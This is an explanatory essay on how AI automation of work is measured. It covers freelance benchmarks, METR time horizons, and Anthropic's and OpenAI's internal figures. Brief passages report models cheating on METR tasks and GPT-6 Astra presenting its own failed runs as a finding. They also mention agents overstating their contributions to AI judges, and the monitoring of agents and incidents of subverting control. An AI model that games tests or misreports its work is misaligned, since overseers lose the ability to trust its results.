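Someone also has to separate the 38 good deliverables from the other 202. The automation rate is the share of deliverables that the evaluators accepted, but a client who used Fable 5 without checking its work would receive all 240. The center's automated judge can't yet separate them, since it accepted two to three times as many projects as people did.

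### Why meeting 65% of the requirements isn't enough

Epoch AI ran a similar test, the Epoch Automation Reports, on its own work, but used a scoring method that gives much higher numbers. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, researching AI data centres, and designing research. Epoch AI gave each model its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. The models had one attempt at each task and no help from people.

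Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met an average of 65% of the requirements, which Epoch AI also applies to its employees. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back each of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it.

Both can be true. Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent for ten product pages, and each page must meet ten requirements, such as the right photograph, the right price and a correct list of the bicycles the part fits. The agent meets 65 of the 100 requirements. If it produced six perfect pages and half of a seventh, she can use six. If it met six or seven requirements on every page, she can't use any page as it is.

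If the agent meets each of a page's ten requirements 65% of the time, and missing one doesn't make it more likely to miss another, a page meets all ten about 1.3% of the time (0.65¹⁰).

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance that a page meets all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Going from 65% to 80% adds about ten usable pages in every hundred, while going from 90% to 99% adds 55. A score like Epoch AI's could therefore improve for a long time before people could leave much work to the agent, and then its work on many tasks might become usable fairly quickly. The true pattern is probably less extreme, because an agent that misunderstands a job usually fails several requirements at once.

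Some requirements are also harder than others, and models may have met mostly the easy ones. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments people could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on how much text the tested models could produce that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Its work might have met every requirement about charts and formatting and still misled anyone who relied on its conclusion.

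Fable 5.1 made a different sort of mistake when it had to design a graphic. It had many examples of Epoch AI's style, but included so much information that the graphic was hard to read, while Epoch AI's designer made a simple chart.

The average also leaves out work that AI already does well enough. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try, and the institute now partly automates this step in its daily work. If all tasks counted equally, putting that task back with a perfect score would raise the 65% to about 68%. Removing such tasks makes sense in a test meant to find what AI still can't do, but the score can then stay well below 100% while AI takes over more of the work.

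Epoch AI has since run the test on newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in that round met the employee standard.

### One researcher's attempt to replace himself

The Automation Reports grew out of a smaller experiment by Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes how he gave agents three tasks from his work and considered whether he would use the results. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task, so a user who spent longer might have got better results.

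Claude Code had to rebuild an interactive website for a complicated economic model, using the published paper and the original site. It produced a working page, but many of the predictions were wrong and some features were missing.

Ho asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article from data he supplied, then gave it two rounds of feedback with about forty comments. The feedback fixed some problems, but he still found so many small errors that he would rather have rewritten the whole article. Feedback of this kind, which agents in the Remote Labor Index don't get, therefore does not guarantee success, at least with this model.

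The worst results came from the dullest task, copying a finished article into the software that publishes Epoch AI's newsletter and website, which takes Ho about two hours. Claude had trouble copying and pasting the text. ChatGPT Atlas, an agent that works in a web browser, copied the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point, its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers. It didn't send the article, but Ho was watching and ready to step in.

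Ho estimated when an agent would do each job well enough for him to use the result. He gave even odds that this would happen by late 2027 for the website, by mid-2028 for publishing an article, and by around the end of 2028 for writing one. Three tasks chosen and graded by one person can't establish a general automation rate, but the standard of success is unusually clear because Ho himself would have had to use the work.

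### Time horizons

Forecasters often prefer the time horizon, which depends less on which jobs are in the test. To estimate it, METR gives a model tasks that took skilled people from minutes to many hours and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve puts the model's chance of success at 50%. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's original study used 170 research and software tasks.

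A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours fails half of the ten-hour tasks, so nobody could leave such tasks to it without checking. The 80% horizon is the length at which the model succeeds four times out of five. It is always shorter, but how much shorter depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *T* is the time a person needs, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* log₁₀ *T*))

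where *a* and *b* are numbers that researchers fit to the results. A large *b* means that success falls quickly. The 50% horizon is then

50% horizon = 10^(1.39/*b*) × 80% horizon

If *b* is 2, the 50% horizon is about five times the 80% horizon, so a model that completes half of ten-hour tasks would complete 80% of two-hour tasks. If *b* is 0.5, the 50% horizon is about 600 times the 80% horizon, and the same model would reach 80% only on tasks that take about a minute.

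Time horizons also differ between kinds of work. Ho cites a finding that METR's horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. If the horizon were 100 times shorter, five hours in programming would shrink to three minutes. This fits his experience with the footnotes.

METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scores attempts in which the model cheated. Suppose ten tasks each take people about 20 hours, and a model completes four properly, cheats on three and fails the rest. Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 40% and a horizon that is probably below 20 hours. Counting it as success raises the rate to 70% and probably puts the horizon well above 20 hours. If the test has few tasks longer than that, the higher estimate depends mostly on where the fitted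 curve happens to cross 50%.

The lower number is more useful to someone who wants to hand over work, because a client who asks for a 3D model doesn't want a picture that only looks like one. The higher number may still matter to someone worried about what the model could do, since finding a way to cheat can also take skill.

The Center for AI Safety tried to calculate time horizons for the Remote Labor Index. A time horizon is the project length, measured by how long the work takes people, at which an agent's success rate falls to 50%. The Center couldn't calculate one because the agents did no worse on longer projects.

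### What workers thought of the results

Mertens and colleagues tested much shorter and more ordinary work. They took tasks from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and kept those where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They wrote realistic examples of each task, and more than 40 models attempted them. People with experience in the job then rated each response from 1 to 9 based on how a manager would view it. A rating of 7 or more meant the response was at least "minimally sufficient" without editing.

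The version published in March 2026 used more than 17,000 of these ratings. The best models of mid-2024 produced acceptable work on about half of the tasks that take people three to four hours. By the third quarter of 2025, the share had risen to about 65%.

The share of acceptable responses averaged 60%, and it fell by only about 7.6 percentage points when a task took ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues compare this kind of progress to a rising tide, in which AI gets somewhat better at nearly everything at once. If success fell steeply with task length, as in METR's results, progress would be more like a wave, and models would go quickly from failing nearly all tasks of a certain length to completing nearly all of them.

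Because this curve is so flat, the same progress can look very fast or rather slow, depending on the measure. The length of task the models could handle at a given success rate doubled every 3.8 months, but each doubling raised success on tasks of a fixed length by only about two percentage points. The failure rate halved every 2.4 to 3.2 years. At that pace, it would take 12 to 16 years to fall from 35% to 1%.

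That last calculation extrapolates far from a short trend, and the models in the study are now old. It mainly shows that a fast-growing time horizon doesn't imply that people will soon be able to stop checking the models' work. Mertens and colleagues also expect near-perfect results to take several years longer than good ones.

Here too, the success rate depends on the standard used. The fitted curves imply that 63% of responses to one-hour tasks were minimally sufficient, about 52% were at least as good as average work, and 28% were of superior quality. These figures include both weak and strong models. Raters accepted 47% of responses in legal work but 73% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study included only tasks that involve text.

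The July 2026 revision of the paper by Mertens and colleagues has more than 60,000 ratings of over 6,000 tasks. They estimate the success rate on tasks of about 1.5 hours at roughly 60% in mid-2024 and over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they expect the best models to do most text-based tasks acceptably 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. In March, they had forecast 80% to 95% by 2029, and called that a fast scenario because progress might slow.

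These rates are far higher than those of the Remote Labor Index for models of the same period. GPT-5, released in August 2025, completed 1.7% of the index's freelance projects. Mertens and colleagues found that the best models of that period, as a group, did acceptable work about 65% of the time on tasks of three to four hours.

Both results can be right, because a minimally sufficient letter is easier to produce than an animation as good as a professional's, and Mertens and colleagues had already removed tasks where a language model seemed unlikely to help. A single automation rate for AI is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what quality of work the test required and which tasks it included.

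### Are the tests too tidy?

Brand and Burnham argue that the tasks in the Remote Labor Index, like those in GDPval, are so self-contained that even a perfect score wouldn't show that AI can do whole jobs. Employees also have to keep in mind their company's policies and plans, which the tests leave out.

APEX-Agents, a test from the company Mercor, is a partial exception. Its 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law take people about two hours on average. The agent has to find the relevant documents among duplicates, half-finished projects and files about other clients. In one task, it must decide whether a leak exposed personal data under European law, and the same folders contain papers about an unrelated client and other countries' laws. A language model checks the answers against a list of facts. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score, at 30%.

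Searching through messy folders is closer to office work than opening three labelled files, but somebody had still written the question, and the folders contained the answer. The designers also used language models to make the tasks harder, so a score of 30% doesn't mean that an agent could do 30% of a lawyer's ordinary work.

A bicycle shop would have the same problem with a test of this kind. Given full briefs, an agent might write excellent advertisements for the spring and autumn sales. The owner would still have to notice that the spring advertisement had brought in customers who bought one discounted tyre and never came back, and decide whether to hold another sale at all.

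The usual reply is that the change in automation rates is informative even if the rates themselves aren't. The Center for AI Safety argues that the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% shows how quickly valuable remote work is being automated, because its projects cover a wide range of such work. Brand and Burnham partly agree. They expect AI that does better on these tests to be more useful in practice, but mainly as an assistant that helps with separate tasks.

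This reply seems right about execution. Better scaffolds probably account for some of the rise, but companies can use them too. The trend is much weaker evidence about starting work or deciding whether to accept it, since the agents didn't have to do either in October 2025 or in July 2026. An agent's automation rate could rise from 15.8% to 90% without the agent getting any better at noticing what a client needs.

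It is also unclear how soon a rising score changes what people do. Ho points out that models had matched professionals on GDPval while AI's effect on the economy remained modest. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because work that is nearly good enough still needs a person to evaluate and fix it. They expect a larger effect as AI meets the full standard on more tasks. So far, their only evidence from Epoch AI's own work is the basic chart.

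## What do AI companies' figures on their own work show?

AI companies can study automation in their own offices, where agents do real work and the records show who asked for it, who corrected it and whether anyone used the result. Such records could cover who starts and accepts work, which tests with ready-made tasks leave out. Most of the figures that companies have published cover less than these records could.

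### Who wrote the code

Google said in April 2026 that AI wrote 75% of its new code. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic's figure covers only merged code, so it leaves out anything a researcher tried and threw away.

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, examined an earlier claim that AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code. A figure like that is easier to reach if it includes scripts that people run once and delete, because they worry less about the quality of those scripts and can leave them to an agent.

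The share also doesn't show whether people write less code than before. Suppose the bicycle shop's programmer writes 100 lines a week. He starts using an agent, which adds 400 lines a week of tests and small tools that the owner would never have paid him to write. AI now writes 80% of the shop's code, but he still writes 100 lines a week. If the agent had taken over 80 of his 100 lines, the share would also be 80%. To tell these cases apart, we need the total amount of code as well as the share.

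Even total code output is hard to interpret. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, tried to estimate from Anthropic's code output how much faster its researchers have become. Each piece of code may need a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to build. If so, and if that work took half of people's time before they had AI, code output could at most double, even if writing code became instant. A larger increase would mean that people were doing less other work per line of code. For example, a team might use agents to test many more ideas in code but find good ones about as often as before, so its code output would grow much faster than its progress. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

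The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude produces more code. The 80% figure doesn't measure this review work, and it would be the same if reviewers approved every change without reading it.

### The same work at 90%, 26% or 0%

In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. The company sampled work from its internal records, weighted it and graded how much of it AI had done. Claude did most of the grading. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the records included messages from the office chat program Slack and other documents.

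The results for August give three very different automation rates, depending on the level at which work starts to count as automated.

| Work counts as automated if | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
|---|---|
| AI does at least large parts of it under close direction (level 3 or above) | Over 90% |
| AI does most of it from a general request (level 4 or above) | 26% |
| AI does all of it (level 5) | 0% |

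The 90% includes the 26%, so about two thirds of the work was at level 3, where a person still directs the AI closely. The 90% indicates how widely Anthropic's staff rely on Claude, but the 0% is the relevant figure for whether a person is needed.

The share at level 4 or above had been below 1% in February. A modest improvement can cause a jump like this, because many tasks may be just below the threshold. Suppose AI does between 20% and 50% of each of a company's tasks, spread evenly over that range, and a task counts as level 4 once AI does more than half of it. At first, no tasks count, but if AI then takes on another eight percentage points of every task, 27% of them do. Anthropic's graders presumably didn't measure such percentages, but the same effect can occur on any scale with a few broad levels.

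The 0% also depends on a demanding reading of level 5. As Mint describes Anthropic's version, an AI at this level would identify a problem, determine what work it required, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement. Epoch AI's wording doesn't clearly require the AI to find the problem. If a researcher asked for an analysis in the evening, and the agent finished it overnight and nobody had to change anything, the job might reach level 5 on Epoch AI's wording but not on Anthropic's. The 0% therefore doesn't show that people helped carry out every task.

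Like transcripts, written records can omit a careful review that found nothing wrong. They can also make work look supervised when someone approved it without reading it.

In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, so people are unlikely to supervise all of them closely. Software checks every action before it happens, and Mint reports that a second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these reach a person. This monitoring is meant to detect threats and harmful patterns of behaviour. It could easily miss a wrong conclusion in an otherwise harmless analysis, so somebody still has to check the research.

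Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. For instance, Claude might take an agent's confident account of its own contribution at face value, as the judges in Advani's customer-service study did. A good check would be for people who know the projects to grade a random sample without seeing Claude's grades. Anthropic plans to publish the measurements regularly and, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'. Those evaluators could carry out such a check.

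### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can therefore meet the definition even if a person chooses the task, defines it and helps with it.

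OpenAI's next goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision. It would start some of the work itself, but OpenAI still describes it as working under human supervision.

The most useful figure in OpenAI's post is the share of successful tasks that involved an intervention. An AI classifier reviewed the tasks that researchers gave to agents, estimated how long each would take a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose from January to July across several ranges of difficulty. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated 4 to 8 hours involved at least one intervention.

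Let *s* be the share of tasks that succeed and *i* the share of those successes in which a person intervened. Then

share of tasks that succeed without an intervention = *s*(1 − *i*)

If *i* is more than 50%, agents complete less than half of the tasks without help, even if every task succeeds. If 70% succeed and 55% of those need an intervention, agents complete about 32% of the tasks without help. The 50% time horizon for unaided work on OpenAI's real research tasks is then below eight hours, and probably well below.

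This is much shorter than the horizon of at least 16 hours that METR measured for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The two figures come from different companies' models and different tasks, so human help may not explain the whole gap. But METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a way to score the result. A researcher at OpenAI may give an agent a vaguer request, see what it produces and then explain what she meant.

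Ramez Naam, a technology writer, reads OpenAI's data as showing that the horizon without human help has been flat. This can be true even though success rates rose. For example, agents might succeed at 50% of a set of tasks in January, with people intervening in 40% of the successes, and at 70% of the tasks in July, with people intervening in 57%. The share completed without help would be about 30% both times. The agents would have become more useful as partners without getting any better at working alone.

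OpenAI's figures probably understate what agents could do alone, because a person may step in when the agent would have recovered by itself, or because she has changed her mind about what she wants. On the other hand, the analysis leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may include a lot of work that only a person could judge. The classifier also can't count edits that someone made after the agent finished, unless they left a trace in the records.

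Some of OpenAI's other figures measure how much the agents run. By mid-August, the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where a workday is eight hours. Agents therefore accounted for 76% of workdays, but this doesn't measure their share of the research, because an agent may spend hours on an approach that fails or run alongside three others attempting the same thing.

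OpenAI also sorted its agents' text into the six categories on Epoch AI's list of research tasks, and high-level planning made up a minimal share. This fits the company's statement that people still judge which ideas to pursue, but the amount of text is a poor guide to who makes decisions. An agent could write thousands of lines while watching a training run for a week and then cancel the run in one sentence, so planning might be a tiny share of agents' text even if they made every such decision.

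In 2026, OpenAI's researchers asked fewer questions in an internal chat channel where colleagues gave technical help. Attendance also declined at the office hours that several teams held for the same purpose, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI says that, to its knowledge, the questions didn't move to another channel run by people. Agents seem to have removed some of the human work of answering questions, although researchers may have asked some in person, which would have left no record.

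### How much faster is the research?

Companies might improve their models faster if AI did more of their research. In September 2026, Anthropic reported in a system card, the safety document it publishes with a new model, that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

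METR made its own assessment while working inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, examining internal data and holding about fifteen interviews with staff. It took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

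This estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimates that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

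METR's figure seems to contradict Anthropic's statement that AI hadn't caused a sustained doubling, but part of the acceleration had other causes. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If this means 80% of the increase in pace, then

speed-up from AI = *g* / (1 + 0.2(*g* − 1))

where *g* is the current pace divided by the earlier one. The bottom of the fraction is the pace that Anthropic would have reached without the additional help from AI.

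| Current pace compared with the earlier one | Pace without the additional AI help | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

If the pace was 2, METR's central estimate, AI made the work about 1.7 times as fast. But METR wouldn't be surprised by a true pace of 1.3 or 3, and a pace of 3 would mean that AI had more than doubled the speed of the work. The last column probably understates the full effect of AI, because Anthropic's researchers were already using it during the earlier period.

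METR and Anthropic have disagreed about how close Anthropic is to the limits in its own safety rules. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't describing her own investigation, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

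The acceleration surprised some close observers. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected it to be substantial, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but he argues in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the details would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. He also promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

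The index may exaggerate the change because it favours tasks whose results are easy to verify, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. These are also the tasks on which agents can most easily try many approaches and keep the best one. Progress may also have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, which would make the later pace look faster. METR's tests of public models face a related problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes abilities relevant to AI research as increasingly hard to measure.

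Even if Anthropic's pace has doubled, that doesn't show how much of the work agents do alone. A company could double its pace with people involved in every project, or automate some projects completely without going any faster. METR's interviews suggest that research at Anthropic advances mainly because people use AI as an assistant, and that fully autonomous contributions matter less so far, though METR sees signs that they will soon play a larger role. The interview findings are consistent with the 0% at level 5, although METR wasn't checking the index.

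### What employees say about their own speed

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. This was about double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers.

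A more basic problem is that an individual can become much more productive at some tasks without the company progressing any faster. If an agent lets the bicycle shop's owner prepare 12 price comparisons in the time that one used to take, she could truthfully report being 12 times as productive at comparisons. But if she needs only one, the other 11 are useless, and the agent saves the shop a few hours at most.

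METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of staff opinion. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research and development, relying partly on a survey of employees' use of the model. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the survey was poorly framed. People also have trouble answering such questions accurately. In METR's trial the year before, programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

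Anthropic's summary also miscounted one missing answer as a "no", which can matter in a small survey. Suppose a company asks 15 employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and 14 answer "no" while one leaves the question blank. Counting the blank as a "no" makes the result look unanimous, though the last employee's view is unknown. Even 15 actual "no" answers would be weak evidence about what the whole staff thinks. If 18% of the staff believed the model could do it, a random group of 15 would include none of them about one time in twenty.

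The yes-or-no answers don't show whether the model helps employees without being able to replace them. An employee who thinks the model makes her research three times as fast but couldn't replace anyone has to answer "no" to that question, and so does a colleague who finds the model useless. METR raised a similar objection to the report's main argument, which overlooked the possibility that AI speeds up research substantially before fully automating it.

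METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but for other reasons, including the results of its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It recommended larger surveys with more detailed answer options, along with other kinds of evidence that could reveal progress earlier.

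### Measures that would reveal hidden work

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, proposed a set of such measures in March 2026. They include how researchers divide their time, the share of research spending that goes to capital such as computers, and the number of incidents in which AI systems subvert people's control.

Of these, the record of how researchers spend their time would best reveal the human work that the companies' current figures miss. For example, a researcher could keep one for a week before she has agents and for another week a year later.

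| Activity | Hours before agents | Hours with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 20 | 3 |
| Writing requests and answering agents' questions | 0 | 7 |
| Reading and testing results | 6 | 16 |
| Deciding what to try | 14 | 14 |
| **Total** | **40** | **40** |

AI might write 90% of her code in the second week, yet she works as many hours as before because she spends all the time she saved on making requests and checking the results. If she completes four experiments a week instead of two, her time per experiment has fallen from 20 hours to 10. This is a large gain, but each experiment still takes more than a full working day of her time.

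Anthropic's figure for the share of AI sessions that its employees spend directing and supervising agents covers a small part of the time people spend directing and checking AI work. Time spent reading a result in another program, or discussing it with a colleague, wouldn't appear in any session.

Capital's share of spending would be much less informative. It rises if a company spends more on computing while its staff costs stay the same, even though people work just as much. It could also rise because computers became more expensive. A count of incidents is meant instead to show whether people are losing control of the systems. A low count may mean that the agents behave well or that nobody is monitoring them closely enough to notice misbehavior.

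Time records have weaknesses too. People fill in timesheets carelessly, and METR's criticism of surveys also applies to an employee's estimate on Friday of how long she spent reading on Monday. Software could log some activities as they happen, but it can't easily detect whether someone with a report open is checking it. A company might get better data by asking a few employees at random moments what they are doing.

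Measuring work in hours can also make the most important human contribution look negligible. The owner of the bicycle shop took a few seconds to notice that three totals were too low, which led to the repair. A record of her day would show only that she had been reading orders.

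## Why can most of the work be automated while the job still needs a person?

Suppose a company has twenty jobs with ten tasks each, and AI does 180 of the 200 tasks without help, so 90% of the tasks are automated. If each job keeps one task that only a person can do, none of the jobs is fully automated. If the 20 human tasks make up two whole jobs, the other eighteen jobs, or 90%, are fully automated. If the human tasks are spread randomly across the jobs, about seven jobs will have none and be fully automated.

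Anthropic's figures look more like the even spread. In August 2026, AI did at least a large part of the work in over 90% of the company's research and development, but none of that work reached level 5.

Studies that score whole occupations have the same problem. In his essay *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, points out that two occupations can have the same average exposure to AI even if the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks in one and spread across all tasks in the other.

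### Amdahl's law

Even if people keep only a small part of a job, that part limits how much faster the job can go. Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and AI takes over tasks that used to fill 90 of them. If AI does those tasks ten times as fast as a person, they take 9 hours. The other tasks still take 10 hours, so the whole job takes 19 hours, which is about 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the job would still take 10 hours.

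Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, makes this general. Let *f* be the share of the original time that went on the tasks AI takes over, and *s* the factor by which AI speeds them up. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the automated part now takes *f*/*s* and the rest still takes 1 − *f*, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

As *s* grows, *f*/*s* shrinks towards zero, and the speed-up approaches 1 / (1 − *f*).

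| Share of the original time that AI takes over | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is 100 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 1.32 | 1.36 | 1.37 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The law uses shares of time, which can be very different from shares of output. Suppose AI writes 90% of a programmer's code, and writing code used to take 30% of her time. If every line took her equally long, *f* is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and she can work at most 1.37 times as fast. If extra review takes 10% of her original working time, the limit falls to 1 / (0.73 + 0.1), or about 1.2. If it takes 27%, she gains nothing.

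Anthropic describes its bottleneck in human code review as a sign of Amdahl's law. It has a similar problem outside engineering, where employees working with its models come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue.

### More code, but not much more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of a gain in coding carries through to the finished product. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They used records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, to help determine when each developer started using AI. They then compared each developer with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier.

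In one study, developers made about 40% more commits (small saved changes to a program) with tools that complete lines of code as they type, 140% more once they also used agents that work alongside them, and 180% more after adding agents that work unattended. But they put out only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that users can install.

| What the researchers counted | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
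|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this pattern to human bottlenecks, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. These bottlenecks probably explain a good part of the fall from 2.5 to 1.3 at the bottom of the table. They are a less convincing explanation for the much larger fall at the top, because AI may write longer code for the same change. Developers may also have put more into each release, which a count of releases would not show. Although the two groups had similar activity beforehand, some people may have started using an agent because they were about to begin a busy project.

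The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has generally risen since mid-2025, but new apps as a group got no more use in their first three months than they did before. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, but we can't tell which from the data.

To explain the shrinking gains, Demirer and colleagues model each stage as a mix of two inputs: what arrives from the stage before, and the effort that goes into the stage itself. From their results, they estimate how well more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. The answer is not very well. Their estimate of this "elasticity of substitution" is 0.25, where 0 would mean that extra code is useless without extra effort to go with it. If the amount arriving from the earlier stage rises by a factor *A* and people's effort stays the same,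 then with this estimate

increase in the stage's output = (θ*A*⁻³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3)

where θ measures how much the stage depends on what arrives. If θ is 0.5, a 1% rise in arriving work at first raises the stage's output by 0.5%. With that value, 2.5 times as much arriving work raises the output by a factor of 1.23, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 1.26. Almost all of the possible gain has already happened.

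Amdahl's law predicts a larger gain because it assumes that people spend the time they save on the remaining tasks. This formula assumes they move no effort to the later stage, so a company that moves its programmers from writing code to reviewing it should do better than the formula predicts.

### When one weak task spoils the result

Some work is worthless if one part goes wrong. A band can't use a drummer who is mostly on the beat, as Imas points out in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* The economist Michael Kremer described this kind of production in 1993 with his O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so nine perfect tasks and one at half quality give a product worth half as much as ten perfect tasks would.

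In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb apply this to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, she can spend more time on the others and do them better. They call this the "focus" mechanism.

Suppose the shop's owner has ten hours to choose the offer for a sale and write the advertisement. If she spends five hours on each, she does both at 80% of the best possible quality, and the sale is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of what it could be. If she spends all ten hours on one, she does it at 95%. An agent can do either task at 75%.

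If the agent writes the advertisement and she chooses the offer, the sale is worth 0.95 × 0.75 = 71%. She gains from the agent's help even though it writes worse than she did. If the agent does both tasks, the sale is worth only 56%. The agent is worth using for the first task if its quality is just over 67%, but letting it take over the second task as well would improve the result only if its quality exceeded the 95% she reaches with her full attention.

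This is one reason the last human task can be the hardest to hand over, even if the task itself is no harder than the others. But the calculation ignores the value of her time, and she might accept the worse sale to get ten hours back.

Employers may need fewer people for a job even if AI can't do all of it. Gans discusses a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. A law firm could instead keep one lawyer in ten. The outcome depends largely on whether cheaper and better legal work brings in enough new clients.

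### One check for several steps

People don't have to check every step that AI does. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. AI can also do a run of steps, called a chain, in which each result goes straight to the next step and a person checks only the last one.

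One example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents it. She can ask AI for the report, let it find and analyse the data, and then check only the report.

A longer chain saves checks but fails more often. Let *t* be the time a person needs to request and check one attempt, and *q*₁ to *qₙ* the chances that AI gets each step right. If AI tries again after every failure, then on average

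person's time = *t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *qₙ*)

where *t* depends only on the last step, because that is the only result the person checks. Demirer, Horton and colleagues give an example with three steps, whose times we can read as minutes.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to request and check one AI attempt | Chance that AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
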